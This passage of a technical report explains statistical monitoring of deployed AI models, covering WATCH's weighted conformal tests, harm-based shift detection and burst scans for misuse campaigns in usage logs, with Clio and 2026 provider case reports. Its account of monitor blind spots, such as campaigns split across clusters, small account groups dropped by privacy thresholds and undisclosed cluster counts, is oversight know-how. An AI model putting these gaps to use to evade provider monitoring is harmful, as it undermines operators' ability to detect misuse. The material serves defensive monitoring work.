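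Even with a tolerance, the monitor will raise an alarm if sicker patients cause a large enough increase in the scribe's errors, so an alarm does not identify the cause. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes risk-adjusted CUSUM charts for a related problem, monitoring how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge of an AI scribe's notes. It recommends reviewing the mix of cases after an alarm, as well as the scribe and the judge.

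*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict which borrowers will default. Its test takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks only whether the borrowers who defaulted were the ones the model had rated as risky. A recession that raises every borrower's odds of default by the same factor therefore causes no alarm. A hospital could treat the monthly number of corrected notes in the same way, but it would then miss an update that raised the odds of an error by the same factor in every note.

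The most direct way to rule out changes in patients is to give two models the same input. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send each prompt to an old and a new model, score both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and have a neural network bet on the difference. At each prompt, the test divides the bettor's money by e^ε, where ε is the tolerated difference. With ε = 0.05, the bettor must gain more than about 5% a prompt for its money to grow. With ε = 0 and at most 2,000 prompts per test, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Meta's Llama 3, and false alarms stayed below 5%. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (2026) develops a more general test for pairs of responses given in the same circumstances.

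To check whether an update has changed the scribe's behaviour, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same recorded consultations and compare the drafts. The vendor would have to keep the old version available and announce its updates, which Zhou and colleagues report vendors often do not do. To compare clinicians' edits as well, the hospital would have to pay someone to correct both drafts of every note.

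## WATCH, a monitor that tolerates expected changes in its inputs

The monitor for the AI scribe can raise an alarm at any lasting change in the notes, whether the scribe or the patients changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns how the inputs have changed and adjusts for it. It should raise an alarm only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed too, or if the new inputs are too unfamiliar to adjust for.

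The WATCH paper illustrates this with a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to receive more young adults, who are well represented in the training data, it doesn't need an alarm. It would want one if the new patients were much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe made sepsis more severe in children.

### Ranking a new error

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days each patient will stay. The hospital has compared the predictions with the actual stays of ten past patients, called the calibration cases. The errors were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 days for the eight younger patients, and 2.5 and 4.5 days for the two older ones.

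A new patient, who is older, stays three days longer than predicted. The conformal p-value expresses the rank of this error among the others:

p = (number of larger errors + u × number of equal errors) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration cases and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The new error counts as equal to itself. One calibration error is larger, so with u = 0.5 the p-value is 1.5/11, or 0.136.

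If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single small p-value is weak evidence of a change, but a long run of them is improbable unless something has changed. WATCH measures how improbable such a run is by betting, as the scribe monitor does. A program that bets on small p-values multiplies its money after each patient by 1.5 − p, a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. WATCH also bets on large p-values and moves money towards whichever bet has been winning. If it starts with $1 and nothing changes, the chance that it ever reaches $100 is at most 1%.

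Now suppose the share of older patients rises from 20% to 80% while the model predicts as well as before for each age group. Most p-values will be small, because older patients have larger errors. Even with a large calibration set, a program that always bet on small p-values would typically reach $100 after about 20 patients, and the hospital would get an alarm even though the model had not changed.

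### Weighting the calibration cases

WATCH corrects for this by giving each case a weight, which is the ratio of how common such inputs are now to how common they were before. An older patient gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a younger one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The p-value then adds up weights instead of counting cases:

p = (weight of cases with larger errors + u × weight of cases with equal errors) / total weight.

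For the older patient with the three-day error, the total weight is 8 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 + 4 = 14, where the final 4 is the patient's own weight. The p-value is (4 + 0.5 × 4)/14 = 0.43, which is unremarkable. The table shows five new patients, each ranked against the same ten calibration cases with u = 0.5. The money comes from betting on small p-values.

| New patient | Error in days | p without weights | Money | p with weights | Money |
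|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 3.0 | 0.14 | $1.36 | 0.43 | $1.07 |
| Older | 5.0 | 0.05 | $1.98 | 0.14 | $1.45 |
| Older | 2.0 | 0.23 | $2.52 | 0.71 | $1.14 |
| Younger | 1.0 | 0.50 | $2.52 | 0.87 | $0.72 |
| Older | 2.8 | 0.14 | $3.44 | 0.43 | $0.78 |

The monitor still detects a real fault when the p-values are weighted. If every error the model made for older patients exceeded 4.5 days, the weighted p-values would average 0.14. The money would grow by about 36% per older patient and reach $100 after about 15 of them.

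Real inputs have many features, so WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish recent inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an 80% chance that an older patient's input is recent, the weight is again 0.8/0.2 = 4. WATCH updates the classifier as new cases arrive.

### Locating the cause

WATCH runs a second monitor alongside the main one. This second monitor uses only the inputs, and ranks each new one by its distance from its nearest neighbours among earlier inputs. The main monitor gives every case the same weight until the input monitor detects a change. WATCH then freezes the calibration set and starts giving cases different weights. Together, the results of the two monitors suggest the cause of a change.

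| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild change in inputs, which the weights handle |
| Change | Alarm | Change in inputs too severe for the weights |
| No change | Alarm | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

WATCH needs an extra rule to detect a severe change. If a new patient resembles nobody in the calibration set, that patient's own weight makes up nearly all of the total weight, and the formula gives p ≈ u, a random number, however bad the prediction was. WATCH therefore sets u to zero when the new case has too much of the weight, which pushes p towards zero and soon triggers an alarm. The limit is 10% if the hospital wants prediction ranges that contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The ten-patient example is too small for this rule, because each new older patient has 29% of the weight.

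### How WATCH performed

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tables of real data, covering health costs, bicycle rentals and superconducting materials, and on two collections of images. They created the changes themselves. In the health data, for example, they selected younger and better-educated people more often after the 500th case. An unweighted monitor then raised alarms, even though its 90% prediction ranges contained the true value more than 90% of the time. WATCH avoided these alarms, and it narrowed the ranges while keeping them correct about 90% of the time.

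The researchers created a harmful change by altering the outcomes for certain inputs. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's error-tracking method, using the latter to count how often the true outcome fell outside the prediction range. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm over 200 runs. The first pair of columns shows results for versions set to allow a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The second pair is for versions that keep restarting, set to average 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

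| Data | WATCH, 1% | Error tracking, 1% | WATCH, restarting | Error tracking, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health costs | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the 1% limit, WATCH raised the alarm three to five times as fast as the error tracker. With restarts, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, but it needed far less computing time, taking under a second on the health data compared with 82 seconds. Part of its advantage probably comes from using the size of each error, while the error tracker recorded only hits and misses. The unweighted monitor raised the alarm as fast as WATCH, so the weights prevent unnecessary alarms but don't speed up the necessary ones.

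On mildly corrupted images, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms for handwritten digits and 12.2 for small colour photographs, compared with 25.4 and 34.3 for the unweighted monitor. It missed slightly more changes than the unweighted monitor when the corruption was mild and slightly fewer when it was severe. But to improve the weights, the researchers had mixed some corrupted images into the clean validation set, which an operator could not do in advance for an unforeseen change.

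### Alarms based on harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas think that monitors should distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, whatever the cause. In a flu season, they point out, the number of ill people changes, and mutations and vaccines may also change the symptoms, so the change is neither purely in the inputs nor purely in the relation. Their null hypothesis is

R_now ≤ R_before + ε,

where R_now is the model's average error, or risk, since monitoring began, R_before is its original risk and ε is the tolerated increase. The monitor computes a lower confidence bound for R_now and an upper one for R_before, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than ε.

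It can be hard to judge by eye whether a change in the inputs will harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas corrupted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Moving the digit within the image looked the least serious to a person, but it was the only corruption they showed that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10%. In a test with three levels of fog added to photographs, only the densest was consistently harmful.

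The two methods can disagree completely. In the hospital example, the average error is 0.84 days for younger patients and 3.5 days for older ones, or 1.4 days overall. The table compares the two null hypotheses, assuming correct weights, enough data and a tolerance of one day.

| Change | Average error afterwards | WATCH | Harm-based monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients rise from 20% to 80% | 3.0 days | No alarm | Alarm |
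| Errors double for younger patients | 2.0 days | Alarm | No alarm |
| All errors halve | 0.7 days | Alarm | No alarm |

In the first row, WATCH raises no alarm, even though the average prediction is now twice as far off and a hospital that plans its beds from these predictions would want to know. WATCH does widen its prediction ranges, so staff who look at them would see the greater uncertainty. In the last row, it raises an alarm about an improvement, because it responds to unusually small errors as well as large ones.

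*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) partly solves this problem. Before monitoring starts, the operator decides how much the inputs may change, based on past variation or the needs of the application, and then tests whether they have changed more than that. The hospital could, for example, treat any share of older patients up to 40% as acceptable.

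### Detecting harm without outcomes

A harm-based monitor needs to know the true outcomes, and these are often late or missing. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict from the inputs where the first will make large errors. Using old cases with known outcomes, they choose a limit q for a large error and a rule for flagging suspected ones. The null hypothesis is

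share of errors above q since monitoring began ≤ original share + ε.

Suppose the rule originally flagged 10% of all cases, made up of 8% that had large errors and 2% that were flagged by mistake. If it now flags 25%, and mistaken flags have not become more common, at least 23% of cases have large errors. The more sensitive of the two tests compares this 23% with the original 8%.

Amoukou and colleagues trained models on 2014 census data from each US state to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to later years. The assumption about mistaken flags held in only about half of these changes of state or year, but where it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point. The test detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 1% of the harmful changes.

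However, the second model uses only the inputs. If the first model gets worse on the same kinds of input, the share of flagged cases stays the same and the method raises no alarm. It can therefore detect a harmful mix shift, which WATCH might tolerate, but would miss a pure behaviour shift.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid this by checking a few true answers. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

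grader's rate on unchecked answers + (true rate − grader's rate) on checked answers.

Suppose a grading model marks 12% of the unchecked answers wrong. It also marks 10% of the checked answers wrong, when 15% really are. Adding the 5 percentage points it missed gives an estimate of 12% + 5% = 17%. A poor grader makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with one checked and fifteen unchecked answers at each step. Harder questions arrived from step 200, and the average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the checked answers. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as grader, it came at about 450. The monitored model never changed, so the alarm correctly indicated harm, but an engineer would have been wrong to take it as evidence of a faulty update.

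### When the weights fail

WATCH's null hypothesis is that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm can come from a failure of either assumption. Suppose the classifier has seen few new patients and estimates that 50% of them are older, instead of 80%. The patient with the three-day error then gets a p-value of 0.30 instead of 0.43, and a run of such values could cause a false alarm. In one of Prinster and colleagues' simulations, WATCH raised an unnecessary alarm when it estimated the weights with logistic regression, which could not separate the old inputs from the new ones. It did not raise the alarm when it used a neural network on the same data.

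Even correct weights reduce the amount of usable data. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) relates the noise in a weighted average to the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

For the ten calibration patients this is 100/32.5, or about 3, because the two older patients provide most of the weight. Weighting could not have helped if the calibration set had contained no older patients. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the general condition that every kind of input that can occur now must have had some chance of occurring in the calibration data. Requests for a feature that an AI service launched yesterday do not meet this condition.

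WATCH's theoretical guarantees also don't cover everything the method does. The usual guarantees of weighted conformal prediction require exactly known weights, according to *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026), which derives bounds on the risk that depend on the error in the weights. WATCH repeatedly uses one frozen calibration set, and its proof covers this only if the set is large enough to match the true distribution of errors. A later revision of the WATCH paper, prepared with help from the AI model Claude Opus 5, added a missing condition to the main theorem, but the condition holds for the kind of change that WATCH monitors.

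WATCH's diagnosis is least reliable when inputs and behaviour change together, as they may when a new model attracts new users. Both monitors then detect a change, and WATCH attributes it to the inputs. If only the behaviour changes, the input monitor detects nothing, so WATCH never freezes its calibration set and keeps adding new cases to it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes how, in such rankings, errors from after the change join the comparison group, so that later errors of the same size begin to look normal. A small fault that WATCH misses at first may therefore become harder to detect.

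### Use with language models

Prinster and colleagues did not test WATCH on language models and left that to future work. An operator could adapt WATCH by training a separate, fixed program to predict from each request whether the model will refuse it. The outcome would be the model's actual response, so a change in the relation between input and outcome would be a change in the model's behaviour. Each outcome would also be available immediately.

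The weekly cycle would still be a problem, because WATCH's null hypothesis allows for one lasting change in the inputs, not for repeated switches between weekday and weekend users. The operator could run one monitor for weekdays and another for weekends. Related requests would also make the bets unfair, as a run of notes from someone who edits heavily does for the scribe monitor. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that adapting the model can strengthen the dependence between scores.

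Work in 2026 has mostly used parts of the method. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies weighting to programs that screen text for harmful content, but relies on a separate detector to trigger it. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) studies weights that change with the prompts, aiming to control a foundation model's risk.

### Variables nobody recorded

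Weights can correct only for differences that appear in the recorded inputs. Suppose an AI service logs the topic of each request and whether the model refused it, but not the text of the request or the user's age. Adults and children both ask health questions, and the model refuses children more often. The table shows two ways the refusal rate for health questions could rise from 9% to 13%.

| | Share of adults | Refusals, adults | Refusals, children | Refusals in the log |
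|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| More children | 60% | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| Changed model | 80% | 10% | 25% | 13% |

If the requests are independent, the log looks the same in the last two rows, a list of health questions with 13% refused at random. Any method that uses only this log must therefore reach each conclusion equally often in both cases. If it reports a model change 95% of the time when the model has changed, it will also report one 95% of the time when more children have arrived instead. WATCH would diagnose a changed relation in both cases, because the recorded topic has not changed.

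Dolin and colleagues note that the assumption of an unchanged relation usually cannot be verified without an explicit test. When the variable that changed is missing from the log, even an explicit test on that log cannot verify it, so the operator needs new information. Replaying old requests would help if the service had kept their text. A random holdback would also help, because it would give the old and new models the same mix of users.

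For refusals, the missing information is usually in the model's input, because the model can treat children differently only if something there distinguishes them. An operator who stores the full input could in principle use it. It is harder to monitor whether medical advice suited the user, because that may depend on an illness or a drug the user never mentioned.

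## Finding misuse campaigns in usage logs

To find misuse, an operator has to look for changes in the users while the model stays the same. A misuse campaign is a large set of requests, often from many accounts, that serves one harmful purpose, such as fraud or covert propaganda. The mix shift it causes is usually tiny.

Suppose a misuse campaign uses 500 accounts, each sending 200 requests a day, on a service that handles a billion requests a day. The campaign's 100,000 requests make up 0.01% of the traffic. If total traffic normally varies by 1% from day to day, it varies by 10 million requests, a hundred times as many as the campaign sends.

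The overall refusal rate is no more useful. Suppose the model normally refuses 1.6% of requests. If it refuses the campaign's requests equally often, the rate does not change. If it refuses all of them, the rate rises to 1.61%. With a billion independent requests, that rise would be about 25 standard errors, so sampling noise would not hide it. But the difference between weekdays and weekends could, because in the earlier example it was 0.6 percentage points, about 60 times as large.

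### Accounts and clusters

Checking each account's request volume separately does not help much either, because some ordinary users also send many requests. If the invented service has 20 million daily users and 2% of them send at least 200 requests, a limit of 200 would flag 400,000 accounts to find 500.

Reading conversations one at a time can also miss a misuse campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas on a network of dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and nobody could have detected the deception from a single conversation.

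An operator can instead compare groups of similar conversations, called clusters:

1. Group the conversations by content, for example by running a clustering program on embeddings of the conversations or of their summaries.
2. Estimate how many requests each cluster should receive, for example from the same weekday in earlier weeks.
3. Test whether the actual number is improbably high.
4. Repeat the test for different periods and for combinations of related clusters, because a campaign may last three hours or three weeks and may cover several topics.

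The second step works only if the clusters stay the same, because clusters redrawn every day have no past counts. The operator can keep last month's clusters and assign each new conversation to the nearest one, putting conversations that resemble none of them in a separate group. Replacing the model that writes the summaries could still move conversations between clusters and create false bursts.

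### Scanning for a burst

Suppose a cluster should receive μ requests in some period and actually receives c, which is more. If the requests arrive independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and a suitable score is

F = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

This score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, like a step of CUSUM, and compares a Poisson distribution whose mean is the observed count with one whose mean is the expected count. A scan statistic is the highest score over all the periods and groups that the operator searches. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff published a widely used version in 1997 for finding clusters of disease on a map.

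For example, a cluster that should receive 10 requests an hour receives 12, 9, 18, 21, 19 and 11 in six successive hours.

| Period | Requests | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 4 | 21 | 10 | 4.58 |
| Hours 4 to 5 | 40 | 20 | 7.73 |
| Hours 3 to 5 | 58 | 30 | **10.24** |
| Hours 3 to 6 | 69 | 40 | 8.62 |
| Hours 1 to 6 | 90 | 60 | 6.49 |

The scan picks hours 3 to 5. A Poisson count with a mean of 30 reaches 58 about once in 270,000 times, so among a million such clusters, about four would reach it in those three hours by chance. The operator has also searched many other periods, which adds more chances for a false alarm. Operators usually correct for this by simulating normal traffic many times, running the whole search on each simulation, and setting the limit at a score that the highest score from a simulation rarely exceeds.

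Combining clusters works the same way. If five related clusters are each expected to receive 100 requests but each receive 125, each count is only 2.5 standard deviations too high and scores 2.89. Together they have 625 requests instead of 500, which is 5.6 standard deviations too high and scores 14.46.

### When ordinary interest comes in bursts

Requests do not arrive independently, because an exam, an election or a viral prompt sends many people to the same topic at once. On the day before the US tax deadline, a cluster that normally receives 1,000 tax questions would receive about 8,000, which is about 220 standard deviations above the mean under a Poisson model. A seasonal baseline can account for the tax deadline, but not for a sudden surge from a viral prompt.

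One improvement is to allow for more variance, as the disease-surveillance algorithm does. If ordinary interest in a topic varies by a fraction v of its average, then

variance = μ + (v × μ)².

With μ = 1,000 and v = 30%, the standard deviation is 302 requests instead of 32. Suppose the operator wants an ordinary cluster to exceed its limit on one day in 10,000. The Poisson limit is about 1,120 requests, while a negative binomial distribution with the larger variance gives about 2,500. If the operator used the Poisson limit, about three in ten clusters would exceed it on an ordinary day, or roughly 300,000 out of a million.

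The higher limit can hide a campaign that the clustering program has split up. A burst of 100,000 requests is obvious in a single cluster, but if the program spreads it evenly over 100 clusters, each receives 2,000 requests instead of 1,000, which is still below the limit of 2,500. Together, the 100 clusters receive twice the expected number of requests. This total is 33 standard deviations above the expected number if interest in each topic varies independently, but only 3.3 if all the topics rise and fall together. Related topics probably behave more like the second case.

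Even with the larger variance, an eightfold rise would be practically impossible by chance, yet people really do ask eight times as many tax questions. A burst test can therefore show that interest in a topic is unusual, but the operator needs other evidence to find out why. The hypothetical bursts below each add 100,000 requests in a day.

| | Exam week | Viral prompt | One company's automated job | Misuse campaign |
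|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 40,000 | 80,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Requests per account | 2.5 | 1.25 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Wording | Varied | Nearly identical | One template | One template |
| Timing | Follows the students' day | Sudden rise, slow decline | Fixed schedule | Accounts active in step |
| Payment | Separate | Separate or none | One known customer | Shared by accounts that seem unrelated |

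An operator would flag the viral prompt by looking only for shared wording, or the company by looking only for heavy use. The campaign stands out because accounts that supposedly belong to different people are active on the same schedule and use the same means of payment. This evidence isn't proof either, because a school that buys 500 accounts with one card and sets every pupil the same exercise at ten o'clock would look much the same.

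### Clio

Anthropic described an early system for this kind of search in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations with Claude.
2. A small Claude model summarises what the user wanted in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details. It also records other attributes, such as the language.
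3. Clio turns each summary into an embedding. A program called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters, so that each one is close to the average of its cluster.
4. A larger Claude model names and describes each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest from outside it.
5. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Analysts browse them on a map, which they can colour by size, growth rate or safety score.

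A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

In ordinary runs, Clio discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a description of a small group might identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later test of whether private information can be extracted from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. A Claude model also removes cluster descriptions that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

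The same rule would discard a campaign run from a handful of accounts. So for safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations into the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. It sorted 84% of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects correctly into 18 categories. They attribute the lower figure partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse. People who checked clusters of real conversations by hand found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

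These are good results for sorting, but they do not show how often Clio would put a small campaign in its own cluster. The test conversations were spread over broad categories, while the invented campaign makes up only one request in 10,000. Outsiders cannot estimate the detection rate because Anthropic keeps the value of k secret, since it would reveal how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

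Clio found real campaigns. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt structure. Anthropic does not generally ban people for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

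Sampling makes it harder to see how many requests each account sent. A random sample of a million requests from the invented service would include about 100 from the campaign, sent by about 90 accounts. Nearly all of these accounts would appear only once, as would accounts sending a viral prompt. An investigator would need the full logs to discover that each account in the campaign had sent 200 requests.

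Clio can also show what an expected burst consists of. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics and ran Clio on them. Many clusters were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. Staff looked more closely at others, and most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

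The number of conversations that safety classifiers flag is a poor measure of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Graduation season or a popular new edition of the game could therefore increase the number of flags even if misuse did not increase.

Clio detects patterns across many conversations, so operators cannot rely on it to find a single extreme case, such as someone who asks one very dangerous question. They need other tools for such cases.

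### How companies found campaigns in 2026

Companies learn of some campaigns from sources other than their logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company notices misuse: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Reports from 2026 describe cases found in most of these ways, although they do not always distinguish the evidence that prompted the investigation from the evidence found later.

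The clearest statistical signals come from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

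One of the prompts looked like an ordinary request for an expert data analyst. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, the accounts also synchronised their traffic and shared payment methods. To work out who was behind the campaigns, investigators used network addresses, other data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

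The MiniMax campaign also shows how misuse can distort a comparison of models. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign's operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 850 each. A campaign at that daily rate would make up 0.3% of the invented service's traffic, 30 times the share of the 500-account campaign but still less than the assumed daily variation of 1%.

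The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a smaller case. Google's systems detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts in real time, before the campaign could expose the Gemini model's full reasoning. Google does not explain which signal its systems used. The May edition recommends that providers analyse network data linked to services that pool access to many AI accounts. Its findings also draw on Google's investigations of break-ins at other organisations.

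Other cases began with a single event or a tip. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. The application named a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of researchers. A burst test would not have flagged that single request.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a tip from Meta led the company to one ChatGPT account used to write political articles about Africa. One such account would hardly affect the size of any cluster. In another case, investigators searched the internet for text that ChatGPT had produced. One prompt had produced seven posts, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts, which confirmed that the text was part of a covert operation. For most cases, OpenAI describes what the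 accounts did but not what first drew attention to them.

| Case | Evidence in the provider's records | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Search-engine spam, found with Clio | Large cluster of similar requests from many accounts | None reported |
| Distillation attributed to DeepSeek | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, repeated patterns | Other companies, in some of the three February campaigns |
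| Attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning | Recognised automatically, signal not disclosed | None reported |
| Virus-research platform | One blocked request | None reported for the first alarm |
| Political articles about Africa | Activity of one account, examined after the tip | Lead from Meta |

These cases show that several kinds of evidence can work, but not how often each does. Companies publish the most notable campaigns they have caught. Large, repetitive campaigns are the easiest to find statistically, so they may be overrepresented. The reports also don't count the innocent customers whose traffic looked synchronised and repetitive, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

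### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when campaigns are rare. Suppose the invented service tests a million clusters every day, and five of them contain a real campaign. The test catches four of the five and raises a false alarm for one innocent cluster in 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms) = 4 / (4 + 100) ≈ 4%.

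The test flags only 0.01% of innocent clusters, but there are so many that they cause 96% of the alarms. If each alarm takes an investigator half an hour, the 104 alarms take 52 hours of work a day. Staff can avoid repeating some of that work by recording that a burst came from a known company and ignoring its next one, as long as the company keeps using the model in the same way.

A stricter limit leaves fewer alarms to review but misses more campaigns. If a limit of one false alarm per million clusters catches only two of the five campaigns, then on average two of the three daily alarms are real, but the other three campaigns go unnoticed.

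Adding a different kind of evidence usually works better. Suppose the operator checks whether the accounts behind each burst share payment methods, and finds that they do in 90% of the detected campaigns but only 2% of the false alarms. Keeping only the alarms with shared payment methods leaves 3.6 real alarms and 2 false ones a day, so 64% are real, and the operator still catches 72% of all campaigns. The improvement depends on what caused the false alarms. If many came from schools and companies that pay for hundreds of accounts, 20% of the false alarms might involve shared payment methods. That would leave 20 false alarms a day, and only 15% of the remaining alarms would be real.

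The false-alarm rate also changes with the users. If a major news event raises it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for a day, there are 1,000 false alarms and only 0.4% of alarms are real. An election campaign could have this effect just when an operator is most worried about political propaganda. The detection rate is uncertain too, because people who run misuse campaigns adapt to the methods used against them.

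An operator that banned every account in a flagged cluster would therefore punish mostly innocent people. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's clusters. When a cluster looks suspicious, authorised staff read the flagged conversations before the company decides whether to remove the accounts.
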